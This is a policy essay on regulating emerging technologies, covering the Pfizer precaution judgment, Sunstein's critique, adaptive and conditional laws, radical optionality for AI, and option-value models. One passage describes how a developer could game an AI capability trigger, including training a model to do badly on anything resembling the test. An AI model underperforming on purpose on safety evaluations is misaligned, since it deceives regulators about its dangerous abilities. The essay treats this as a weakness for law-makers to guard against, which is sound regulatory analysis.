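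The court's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002), defines risk as involving some probability that the harm will occur. Experts must therefore assess the danger as thoroughly as the urgency allows, while the politically responsible authority decides how much risk society should accept. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a parallel judgment on another of the four antibiotics, the same judges explained that the assessment matters because precaution lets an authority seriously damage a company's legal position on incomplete knowledge. A careful scientific procedure is the company's main protection against arbitrary treatment.

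The judges barred authorities from taking "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture", as quoted in *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002). Nobody can prove that an additive carries no present or future danger, so a standard of zero risk would justify banning any additive. Authorities do not have to prove the risk, but the data available at the time must adequately support it.

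Pfizer had a reasonable case that the Council had failed this test. The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition had reviewed Denmark's evidence, found no immediate risk to public health there, and asked for figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. The Council's evidence consisted of resistant bacteria in meat and in the gut of one Dutch farmer, a laboratory experiment in which bacteria exchanged resistance genes, and another experiment in live rats. Neither side called this conclusive. The Council's expert witness told the court that better proof was practically unobtainable because nobody can observe two bacteria exchanging genes outside a laboratory.

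When the judges asked what evidence would justify a ban, Pfizer named the first infection, the first proof of colonisation or the first proof of transfer to a human. The judges replied that a principle meant to prevent such events would be useless if authorities had to wait for one to happen. The Council could also depart from its committee's advice, provided it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. A House of Lords committee and the Dutch Health Council had both favoured withdrawing such products.

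The judges then considered proportionality. In EU law a measure must suit its purpose, be the least burdensome of the suitable options, and not have disadvantages out of proportion to its aim. The judges treated cost-benefit analysis as one application of this test, and they could use data from Sweden, which had banned antibiotic growth promoters in 1986. Swedish animals suffered serious health problems for about three years, and farmers lost an estimated 74 million kronor on pigs and 12 million on poultry. But total antibiotic use on farms fell, and productivity recovered except for a 2 percent loss in pig farming. The judges accepted that countries with denser herds might do worse. Pfizer suggested less restrictive measures, such as closer veterinary control or a gradual phase-out, but could not show that they would work, since resistance is almost irreversible once it has spread.

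These requirements may have constrained the Council only loosely. The judges would intervene only if it had made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. The commentary *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court of First Instance* criticises them for applying their own requirements leniently. Segnana, who approves of the judgments, supplies examples. The scientific committee had dismissed the rat study without giving reasons. The judges did not accept this as a scientific opinion, but they excused the Council from obtaining a proper one. In Alpharma's case, nobody had asked the committee about the specific antibiotic, and the judges let the Council reason from related drugs.

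The ban's preamble described it as an "interim protective measure", and the Commission had to re-examine it by the end of 2000 in light of research then under way. The judges cited that duty in the ban's favour. But virginiamycin never returned to European feed, and in 2006 the EU ended the use of the remaining antibiotic growth promoters too.

### Sunstein's objection

The American law professor Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against strong versions of the principle, notably in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). A regulator required to stop anything that might cause serious harm would have to keep a new drug off the market, because it may have side effects, and also allow it, because patients may die without it. Regulation itself carries risks, so the rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy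 Transition* cites his phrase for the result, a "paralysing effect". Sunstein argues that people think the rule gives guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

Two trade associations supporting Pfizer made much the same argument in court. They predicted that without growth promoters more animals would fall ill, farmers would use more antibiotics as medicine, and resistance would rise. A judge applying a purely prohibitory principle would have no way to choose between that danger and the one the Council feared. The judges compared the two dangers. They cited the view that small doses over long periods may breed more resistance than large doses over short ones, and concluded that ending the routine doses would partly offset any growth in medical use.

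The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected on different grounds, arguing that "safety comes from use": engineers make technologies safer by trial and error, and a regulator who forbids the trial never learns whether the danger was real. Todt and Luján (2014) reply in *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation* that critics treat several kinds of precaution as one, and that the kinds in use depend on scientific work and often stimulate new methods and products. They don't claim that precaution never blocks a useful invention. Wildavsky's argument is persuasive for most products, but it assumes that people survive the error and can learn from it, an assumption that fails for the rare catastrophes Wiener describes.

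One reply to Sunstein is that the strong version of the principle he criticises hardly appears in international law. Principle 15 only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay, which is too weak a requirement to produce the contradictory demands he objects to. But it also settles very little. Beyleveld and Brownsword's *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning* illustrates this with mobile phones. Suppose experts agree that phones cause headaches, and regulators decide that the benefits outweigh this harm. If the experts then become unsure, the case for restriction is stronger only if some of them now suspect a more serious harm.

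Another reply is to weigh risk against risk, as the judges did. The OECD recommends this for energy technology, where refusing a new low-carbon source can prolong the use of coal and gas. It imagines a regulator deciding whether to approve the first steam engine with today's scientific knowledge. A ban would have prevented much of global warming, but also the escape from widespread scarcity. The OECD suggests permission with periodic review, or a series of small pilots. Either approach avoids the paralysis, but precaution then looks a lot like ordinary risk management with unusually poor data.

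Sunstein himself proposed a version of the principle limited to catastrophic risks. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argued that regulators facing uncertainty should compare the worst outcome under each option. If one is much worse than the other, they should avoid it unless doing so is "extraordinarily burdensome". The rule does not forbid everything, because few dangers qualify and regulators must consider the burden of avoiding them. It gives no clear answer when both options have a disastrous worst case, as they might if abandoning a risky energy source made severe warming more likely.

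Philosophers have also disputed whether precaution can work as a formal rule for choosing between actions. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* replies to three of his premises. One is that a small enough change in the chance of disaster can always balance a change in ordinary benefits, which is doubtful if the two cannot be measured on one scale.

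### When nobody can give a probability

Beyleveld and Brownsword agree with the critics that regulators should normally weigh the benefits lost through a restriction. Their own principle applies only under "extreme uncertainty", when experts can say only that the harm is neither certain nor impossible. Its probability could then lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so regulators cannot calculate an expected harm by multiplying probability by severity.

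A regulator in this position can err by restricting a harmless activity and losing its benefits, or by permitting a harmful one and allowing the damage. Beyleveld and Brownsword say it should avoid whichever error would be less acceptable. Their example is the Icelandic volcano that closed much of Europe's airspace in 2010, assuming for the sake of argument that nobody knew how ash affects aircraft. Needless cancellations would be a nuisance, but crashes would kill people, so the regulator grounds the planes. That decision is rational even if the ash turns out to be harmless. The same reasoning can favour permission if losing the benefits would be the worse error.

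Beyleveld and Brownsword extend the method to cases in which experts can give only a range of probabilities. Suppose a project has a 30 to 70 percent chance of bringing in €10,000 and a 5 to 20 percent chance of causing €20,000 of damage, and nobody can say which figures within those ranges are more likely. An optimist expects a gain of €7,000 and a loss of €1,000, or a net gain of €6,000. A pessimist expects a gain of €3,000 and a loss of €4,000, or a net loss of €1,000. Wrongly refusing the project would sacrifice €6,000 in expected value, while wrongly approving it would cost €1,000. Beyleveld and Brownsword instead compare the €7,000 gain with the €4,000 loss, but they also conclude that the project should go ahead.

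The principle's weakness is that it is hard to decide when it applies. Once decision-makers stop weighing probability, a sufficiently terrible imagined harm will outweigh almost any benefit, however thin the evidence for it. Beyleveld and Brownsword think that whether a fear needs empirical support depends on the kind of uncertainty. The Pfizer judges held that it always does, which is the safer rule for a legislature because lobbyists can invent catastrophes more easily than scientists can rule them out.

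### How far anticipatory law differs

In principle, precaution allows action despite ignorance, whereas anticipatory law is based on a specified projection, such as the panel's ten-year estimate for desktop machines. The Council banned virginiamycin without estimating how many people would fall ill, or when.

But the judges would not have accepted ignorance alone as grounds for the ban, and the Danish report behind it was itself a projection. Danish doctors were not yet treating people with the related drugs, so the report acknowledged that there was no acute threat. It warned, without giving a probability or a date, that this could change and that continued use in feed would then increase the danger. Pariotti finds the same tension in the Commission's guidelines, which apply precaution to risks that nobody can quantify but place it within risk management, whose usual methods assume that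 risks can be quantified.

A projection about an unbuilt machine might also satisfy the Pfizer test. Chemists could use the three-step model to show how a longer sequence would produce a poison, much as the Council reasoned from one antibiotic to another. But if the panel had no data to support its 30 percent figure, a judge could fairly call it conjecture.

Anticipatory law differs in its default response from the prohibitory version of precaution, but only slightly from other versions. Strong precaution starts from restriction, as the pesticides regulation does, while an anticipatory legislature can choose among instruments. The Commission's guidelines also allow a choice, since the response may be a research grant and a restriction must give way to a less burdensome measure that protects equally well. Pariotti goes further and recommends combining reactive, proactive and anticipatory measures,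 with codes of conduct alongside binding law.

Finally, precautionary measures are meant to be provisional, whereas the duties in an anticipatory statute normally stand until the legislature amends it. World Trade Organization rules on food safety, for example, require a government that acts on insufficient evidence to seek more evidence and review its measure within a reasonable time. On paper, EU precaution is therefore more flexible than anticipatory law.

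Precautionary measures can last a long time in practice. Under the European Commission's approach, their duration depends on the state of the science and they need no end date, so a ban may continue for as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high. The OECD reports that periodic review is uncommon. It adds that bans, as with genetically modified crops, tend to convince the public that a technology is intolerably dangerous, which makes the bans harder to lift. Authorities often have little guidance on what should prompt a review or who has to produce the evidence for it.

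## Adaptive regulation, conditional laws and building capacity to regulate

A precautionary ban can outlast the doubts behind it because nobody has to reconsider it. Adaptive regulation builds reconsideration into the original rule. Its instruments differ mainly in who, if anyone, must act to change or keep the rule. After a scheduled review, the rule changes only if an agency decides to alter it. Under a sunset clause, it expires unless the legislature votes to keep it. With an automatic trigger, new duties begin without a vote.

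### Scheduled review

The best-developed example is American air quality law. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for common pollutants every five years. In each review, as McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) describe in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. For particulate matter (soot and other fine particles), Congress also funded a ten-year research effort to inform the coming reviews. Regulators had started with visible black smoke. As studies linked harm to smaller particles, they moved the standard to those under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling these particles accounts for roughly two-thirds of the benefits of all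 US regulation.

Even this programme runs late. The agency has missed the five-year schedule, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders.

A review can also weaken a rule. In 1990 California required that 2 percent of each large carmaker's sales be zero-emission vehicles by 1998, rising to 10 percent by 2003, and promised to review the programme every two years. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, report that the reviews eventually led the state to relax the targets, which they see as making the programme more feasible. The reviews may have shown that the targets were unrealistic, or they may have given carmakers a chance every two years to fight sound targets.

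Changes in the economy can weaken the case for a rule as much as changes in science. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), discusses the American fuel-economy targets that the government set in 2012 for the years to 2025, with a review due in 2017. By early 2016 oil was much cheaper than the government had assumed, so the original cost-benefit case was in doubt before the review began.

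Wegener's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) proposes a gentler design, with scheduled but non-binding reviews in which officials compare a rule's original assumptions with what happened. Agencies would probably resist this less, but they could also ignore it more easily.

### How rarely agencies plan to revise their rules

McCray and colleagues tried to find out how common planned revision is. They used a 1996 lawyers' report and their own enquiries to assemble 32 US federal initiatives that people had described as programmes for revisiting existing rules. They counted an initiative as "planned adaptation" only if it had actually taken place, involved substantive changes, and combined a prior commitment to reconsider the rule with an organised effort to gather new evidence. Five of the 32 met these criteria.

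More than half failed because they dealt only with minor requirements or because the researchers could not confirm that they had taken place. Six of these were published promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept one. Some agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence, while others had gathered evidence without changing rules. The highway safety agency produced a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no case where it had used one to adjust a rule.

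The five that passed were air quality standards, aircraft safety, drug monitoring after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The drug programme was a weak example because it relied on busy doctors to suspect and report side effects. The nutrition reviews had lost steady funding and went ahead only when someone could find enough sponsors.

The share among all American regulatory programmes must be much lower than five out of 32, because the sample consisted of initiatives that already had a reputation for planned revision. However, the search was informal, its authors call it preliminary, and reviews that nobody could confirm may still have happened. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, likewise note that every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules and that progress has been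 slow. They blame this partly on a mismatch between the goals of review and the institutions that carry it out.

Agencies have legitimate reasons to resist adaptive regulation. Officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered new rules. An agency that changes its mind may look weak, and companies may resent paying to comply with a rule that could soon disappear. Companies often prefer a poor but stable rule to a changing one. At the IRGC conference, Kenneth Oye, who co-wrote the survey, added that established companies like the rules they have prospered under and expect revisions only to make them stricter.

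Where planned adaptation exists, the pressure for it came from outside the agencies. All five programmes also separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. For example, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft in 1974, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the transport department. The board investigates accidents but cannot rewrite the safety rules. It has still made well over 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80 percent of them. A legislature that wants a rule to adapt should therefore put the review date, the research money and an independent assessor into the statute, because an agency is unlikely to create them itself.

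### Sunsets, delegation and sandboxes

A sunset clause, often set at five years, counters inertia more strongly than a review because the programme ends if legislators do nothing. American legislators have used sunset clauses to force regular decisions on tax breaks for wind and solar power. Marchant and Stevens base their case for sunset clauses on this reasoning and do not count how many laws lapsed or improved as a result.

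A law that expires by default gives its opponents an advantage, because they only have to block its renewal. This is a particular problem for rules against rare disasters, since several years without one can make a useful safeguard look unnecessary. The adaptive statute on desktop chemical machines would lapse after six years unless renewed, while the chemists' forecast covered ten. Parliament could let the law lapse because it had seen no accidents, and a dangerous machine could arrive in year seven.

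Delegated rule-making leaves the purpose of a law with the legislature and the details with an agency. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends this for definitions that will soon be out of date. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model for a leading system. Changing the bill's figure would have required new legislation, whereas an agency could have revised its own definition sooner. Earlier drafts of the bill left the definition to a regulator. Legislators probably added the fixed cost limit to reassure small companies and win political support.

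Delegation is quicker only if the agency's own procedure is quick. Many major US rules take six to eight years, according to Marchant and Stevens, and revising one takes about as long. Agencies can issue some rules faster, but a single objection may force them back to the full process. Courts have often struck down agencies' attempts to adapt more freely. Wider emergency powers would help agencies adapt faster, but would also give unelected officials more of the important choices.

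In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product on a limited number of customers under supervision, with some of the usual rules relaxed. Staged drug approval works in a similar way. From 2014 to 2016 the European Medicines Agency ran a pilot in which it would approve a drug for a small group of patients first, then for more as evidence arrived. The agency judged the pilot a success and planned to make the method a regular option. However, it accepted only a minority of the proposals companies submitted. A German health-care institute also objected that nobody had worked out how data from ordinary use could support reliable conclusions about a drug's benefits and harms.

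Small trials are bad at finding rare harms. If a product seriously injures one user in 10,000, a sandbox with 1,000 users has only about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one injury. A trial with no injuries is therefore good evidence against common faults but very weak evidence against rare, severe ones.

### Adaptation as the default, and its limit

Rowell and Wiener's George Washington University working paper *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (September 2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. It identifies four features that make such technologies hard to regulate: regulators begin with little information, the technology keeps changing, it may bring extreme tail risks or extreme benefits, and people may react to the regulation itself by getting around it or turning against it.

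Adaptive regulation suits conditions where information is lacking and change is constant, because regulators can learn something from each review. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) lists its drawbacks as monitoring, repeated decisions and uncertainty for anyone who invests based on the current rule. He considers it most useful where regulators expect to learn a lot.

Tail risks need a different approach, and Rowell and Wiener recommend that officials specify the extreme outcome and then use scenario planning to imagine it before it appears. For the desktop machine, this exercise might have revealed what the chemists' forecast missed, a new type of cartridge that makes even a three-step model dangerous. But a scenario places no duty on anyone, and adaptive regulation is also limited because, as Wiener points out, societies cannot learn from the rarest catastrophes.

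Regulators who learn from experience by default therefore need other instruments for the worst risks, and the case for anticipatory law is strongest for those risks. To deal with the reactions, Rowell and Wiener advise regulators to prepare to cope with harm as well as to prevent it.

### Preparing to recover from harm

*Resilience* is about coping with harm from technology. Marchant and Stevens sort the tools for governing technology by whether they apply before or after harm and by how permissive they are. Risk analysis and precaution both apply before harm, but risk analysis tends to permit a technology and precaution tends to restrict it. Liability and resilience both apply afterwards, and resilience is the more permissive. Officials plan for resilience in advance and put the plan into effect when something goes wrong.

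Some of the tools, such as monitoring products after sale, improve decisions. Others help limit damage. These include powers to recall a product, stockpiles, backup safety systems, "kill switches", and bonds or insurance that guarantee money for repairs. Bonds are harder on small firms, so Marchant and Stevens would reserve them for technologies that pose a credible risk of serious damage.

Recall powers can make regulators less restrictive at the start, because a regulator that can withdraw a product later has less reason to delay it. The US Department of Agriculture loses its authority over a genetically modified crop once it approves the crop for sale. Marchant and Stevens think this probably makes the department too cautious before approval, because it cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

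The approach works only where recovery is possible. Marchant and Stevens accept this, and name the genetic modification of flu viruses as work that calls for strict precaution. In 2017 they placed artificial intelligence among the technologies suited to resilience, because they considered its catastrophic risks "diffuse and distant". That judgement is harder to defend now, since by April 2026 Winter and Bullock could cite reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. A kill switch would also do little to stop copies of a model that are outside its developer's control.

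One tool is the back-up rule, which takes effect only if a lighter regime fails. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, a region that misses an air quality standard automatically faces stricter requirements. Several studies of voluntary programmes have found that this kind of regulatory threat was a key reason the programmes succeeded.

### A law that waits for its trigger

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes building much of AI policy from conditional laws. A legislature would pass them now, and their duties would begin if AI had a specified effect or reached a specified capability. He combines these triggers with sliding scales, which increase a duty as a measure rises, and decision trees, which prepare different laws for different outcomes. For example, one branch might provide extra unemployment benefits and raise taxes on the rich if job losses mounted, while another might improve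 sick leave and cut corporate subsidies if jobs grew.

Skladany expects conditional laws to help legislators who hesitate because experts disagree about the future, since they would no longer have to rely on one forecast. Companies would also know the rules in advance, but this benefit is limited because, as Skladany stresses, the legislature could amend the laws at any time. The choice of measure matters more, since his unemployment trigger could raise taxes during an ordinary recession that AI didn't cause.

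AI companies have already adopted voluntary versions of conditional laws, known as if-then commitments, promising certain safeguards if a model acquires a certain ability. Skladany objects that these pledges do not cover every developer, carry no penalties and let private firms decide how much safety is enough.

His own triggers are mostly sketches, such as "a predetermined AI benchmark". A complete one, for the danger that an AI model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, could read like this:

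1. This Part applies to any AI model that raises untrained people's success at a test task by 20 percentage points or more. The task is a harmless stand-in for growing a dangerous virus. At least 100 adults without laboratory training attempt it with the model, and a similar group attempts it with only an internet search engine.
2. A developer must submit each new model, and each major update, to the National Testing Institute 90 days before release. The institute keeps the task secret, tests a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and publishes its finding within 60 days. Ministers may not overrule the finding. A developer may challenge it in court, but the duties apply in the meantime.
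3. From 30 days after a positive finding, the developer may supply the model only with safeguards that the institute has tested on the same task. The developer must verify the identity of any customer who gets fuller access for biological research. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against theft.
4. The duties lapse after three years unless the institute repeats the trial and confirms the finding.

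The 20-point figure is only illustrative, and choosing a good one requires weighing false alarms against missed warnings. The duty to submit models has to begin immediately, because otherwise nobody would know when a model had reached the threshold. If the legislature has picked the right measure, the heavier duties can take effect within 90 days instead of six to eight years.

Companies would have several ways to game it. A developer could train a model to do badly on anything that resembled the test. It could sell a general model and a separate biology tool, each below the threshold, for customers to combine. It could make a long series of updates, each too small to count as major. It could also exploit chance, because a model whose true effect is exactly 20 points will score below 20 about half the time. If the developer could request three trials and keep the lowest result, that result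 would be below 20 about seven times in eight, so the institute should pool the results of every trial. IRGC's report describes a useful precaution from Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who suggests hiring "red teams" to look for such tricks before a rule takes effect, while it is still easy to change.

Even a well-drafted trigger would leave gaps. If a developer releases a model that scores 15 points for public download, and others then modify it until it would score 30, duties on the original developer come too late. The trigger also covers only one route to one kind of harm.

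### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, would put off most substantive rules and spend the time preparing to write good ones. They call the strategy radical optionality, because it tries to keep as many choices as possible open to democratic governments. It rests on four assumptions:

- Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years.
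- Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks it will have, or which policies would suit it.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Competent institutions take years to build.

Winter and Bullock would start by requiring companies to share information. They distinguish transparency rules, under which companies publish information, from reporting rules, under which they send it to an agency. Publication lets outside researchers check the material, while confidential reports can include trade secrets and details that would be dangerous in public. The burden can be small. A reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock would later add independent audits. They also want to protect employees who warn the government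 about a serious danger even when their company has broken no law, which many existing whistleblower laws don't do.

The government also needs people who can understand the reports. In a shorter version of the argument, published in July, Bullock (2026) calls for making it easier to hire technical experts. He notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart. The plan's legal powers include if-then rules and definitions that an agency can update.

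Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on building capacity to regulate. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of being useless, the remaining 5 percent would justify the cost, given what is at stake. This argument is too broad, since it would justify nearly any budget and doesn't help governments choose between two projects. Their more modest point, that a testing laboratory is cheap compared with a badly regulated industrial revolution, is convincing without it.

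They reject strict precaution for reasons much like Sunstein's. They are also not persuaded that the risk of catastrophe justifies restricting AI, because authoritarian states would probably continue the research and advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They accept that the European version of precaution, which weighs costs and benefits, may be compatible with their plan.

They object to anticipatory governance on the grounds that governments have been "terrible" at predicting technology. They use the term to mean regulating ahead of need based on such predictions, which is closer to anticipatory law than to the wider practice the OECD describes. They contrast the hands-off treatment of the early internet with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Like Dickinson and Frazier, they also warn that a bad rule is hard to undo.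 The internet is a doubtful example, though, because the California report on frontier AI uses the internet's insecure design to show the harm of waiting.

### Whether this is anticipatory law by another name

Winter and Bullock concede that "some degree of anticipation is necessary", since they too predict that transformative AI may arrive and may have military uses. Much of their plan also needs legislation. The Commerce Department based its proposed reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a legal basis that some conservatives disputed. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A reporting duty needs its own statute if it is to survive a change of president.

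Parts of the plan fit the definition of anticipatory law and parts do not.

| Measure | Who must do something new | Prediction behind it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring experts and funding test laboratories | The government | Officials will need skills that take years to acquire | Anticipatory governance |
| Reporting duties | Developers | Models may become dangerous, and regulators will need a record by then | Anticipatory law |
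| Whistleblower protection | Employers, who may not retaliate | Staff may see a danger before any company breaks a law | Anticipatory law |
| If-then rules | Developers, once a model meets the condition | A particular ability would be dangerous | Anticipatory law in conditional form |
| Definitions set by an agency | The agency, which must keep them current | Today's categories will go out of date | Adaptive regulation |

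Radical optionality is therefore partly anticipatory law, but most of it rests on a much less demanding forecast. The legislature only needs to know that it may need information and skilled staff before it can find out which harm will occur, or when. A false alarm would also do less damage. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled, and the main loss would be public money. Their objection to prediction counts against detailed rules about a distant technology but has little force against reporting duties, which they support. It also applies to their if-then rules, because whoever drafts the condition has to guess which ability will matter.

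Postponing the substantive rules leaves open who will decide when to adopt them. Bullock admits that libertarians may expect a government with new powers to invent reasons to use them, and he cannot promise that no agency will abuse them. It seems at least as likely that an agency will fail to act. The highway safety agency in the survey by McCray and colleagues had staff, data and legal authority, yet it studied its rules for years, apparently without changing them. An AI agency could likewise collect alarming reports without acting on them while the industry grows harder to regulate. A reporting statute could reduce that risk by requiring the agency, within a fixed period after a serious warning, to propose a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so.

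## Formal models of when to legislate

Winter and Bullock want governments to keep their options open. Economists have worked out the value of doing so, which depends on what the decision-maker expects to learn by waiting and what irreversible changes might happen in the meantime.

### The value of waiting

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article the same year, studied irreversible decisions. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that somebody can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and nobody knows what either use will be worth in the second period until it begins.

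Suppose a dam would be worth 60 in the second period, and the untouched valley would be worth either 100 or nothing, with even odds. The valley is worth 50 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. A planner who waits keeps the valley if it turns out to be worth 100 and builds the dam otherwise, which yields 80 on average. The extra 20 is the option value of waiting. In general, this value equals E[max(dam, valley)] − max(E[dam], E[valley]), where E means the average over possible futures, and it is never negative. The planner should build at once only if having the dam in the first period is worth more than 20. Fisher shows that the same formula applies to a company deciding whether to postpone building a factory.

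In the original argument, the option value of waiting counts against the developer and so protects the valley. *The value of waiting in lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2004) applies the same reasoning to statutes, with the law in place of the dam. Legislators cannot recover the cost of making a law that fails, are unsure of its benefits, and can usually postpone it. A bill may therefore be worth delaying even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, list the conditions that favour delay in this model: the costs of lawmaking are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule will be worth more later, and it would do little good in the short run.

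A distant technological danger seems to meet all of these conditions, and opponents of AI legislation have taken up the argument for waiting. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) says that regulators hold an option they can exercise when they know more, and that until then they can rely on consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. But delay is riskier for a legislature than for a company that loses some profit by building its factory late, because the harm may happen before the legislature acts. Rinehart adds that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection is only useful if it leaves time to respond.

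The OECD points out that waiting has option value only when there is an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land, a case that Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call "independent learning". Much of what legislators need to know about a new technology doesn't arrive that way. If companies keep their accident records private, a parliament can wait ten years and know little more. Parisi and colleagues extend their model to laws that produce information once they are in force. The prospect of that information is a reason to legislate sooner, and Casper and colleagues make essentially the same argument for process regulation.

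People also prepare for a law before it takes effect. In Fagan and Khan's own model, a crisis may strike at a random date. Lawmakers announce when a protective rule will begin, and citizens decide how much to spend on precautions that make it more effective. The later the rule begins, the less they spend, because the crisis may well come first. For example, householders have more reason to repair their homes behind a planned sea wall if they expect it soon. Lawmakers should therefore choose an earlier date than they would if citizens' behaviour were fixed. Fagan and Khan assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same thing, which may be true of hospitals stocking antidotes but not of a manufacturer that would rather not fit a lock.

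### When nobody can undo the harm

The risk of irreversible harm favours legislating early over waiting, because permitting a dangerous activity now may rule out later choices, whereas lawmakers can still keep or lift a restriction. Wiener (2017) concludes in *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* that such a risk may justify acting first and studying afterwards.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Restrictions can also have irreversible costs. A power company that installs expensive filters cannot get its money back if the pollutant proves harmless. A legislature therefore has to ask which mistake would be harder to recover from, restricting something harmless or failing to restrict something harmful.

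The best-known formal treatment is by Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. They compare two countries that face the same pollutant, whose harm is uncertain, to determine which should cut back more today. One country expects its scientists to learn more about the danger, and the other expects no new knowledge.

In the model, people consume an amount c₁ of the product now and c₂ later. A fraction d of c₁ stays toxic, so the later damage is x(dc₁ + c₂), where x is the unknown severity. Scientists report on x between the two periods, before people choose c₂. Expecting the report has two opposite effects on c₁. People can adjust later with better knowledge, so they feel better off and consume more now. But they will also consume heavily after good news, which exposes them to more risk later, so cautious people consume less now to prepare for it.

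The balance depends on how people value consumption, described by a utility function v. Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike gambles. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly they save when their future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues find that better information leads to more restraint today only if P is greater than 2A. For the most common utility function, which has a constant relative risk aversion of g, A equals g/w and P equals (g + 1)/w at consumption level w, so the condition reduces to g < 1. Published estimates of g range from 0.1 to 100. A value of about 30, which fails the condition, would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds.

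Gollier and colleagues then add irreversibility by assuming that nobody can remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. This always favours restraint, but the total effect still depends on g. In their simulations with g = 0.5, the prospect of informative research cuts today's consumption from 10 to 4 if people can clean up the pollutant, and to less than 2 if they cannot. With g = 1, research makes no difference until it is informative enough for the clean-up limit to matter. With g = 2, the two effects conflict, so today's consumption can rise or fall.

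Irreversible harm is a reason to act early instead of waiting, but only under conditions that may not hold. Gollier and Treich write in a book chapter that the rule "more uncertainty, more flexibility" has a weak economic basis. If those conditions fail, the country that expects research should restrict the pollutant somewhat less than the country that expects none. Both may still have good reason to restrict it, so this is not a case against precaution.

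### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies the timing for a whole economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random date, and each sector then using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how good the technology has become. Some of those sectors cannot switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming.

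In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of a disaster at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the affected sectors are then stuck with the technology, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. By Bayes's rule, the 20 percent chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3 percent after 40.

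In the model, the best policy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and then faster. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. No sector switches until about year 18, and fewer than a third have switched by year 30.

If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The first sectors switch earlier than they would with slower improvement, in about year nine, but most switch much later. Surprisingly, a more promising technology should spread more slowly overall, partly because the possible damage grows along with the technology. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of it.

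The initial delay is long largely because the new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. A technology that was already far better would justify an earlier start. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. They note that experiments in a few sectors might be worthwhile if use reveals the risks, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. For example, a good lock on the desktop chemical machine might be better than a slower rollout.

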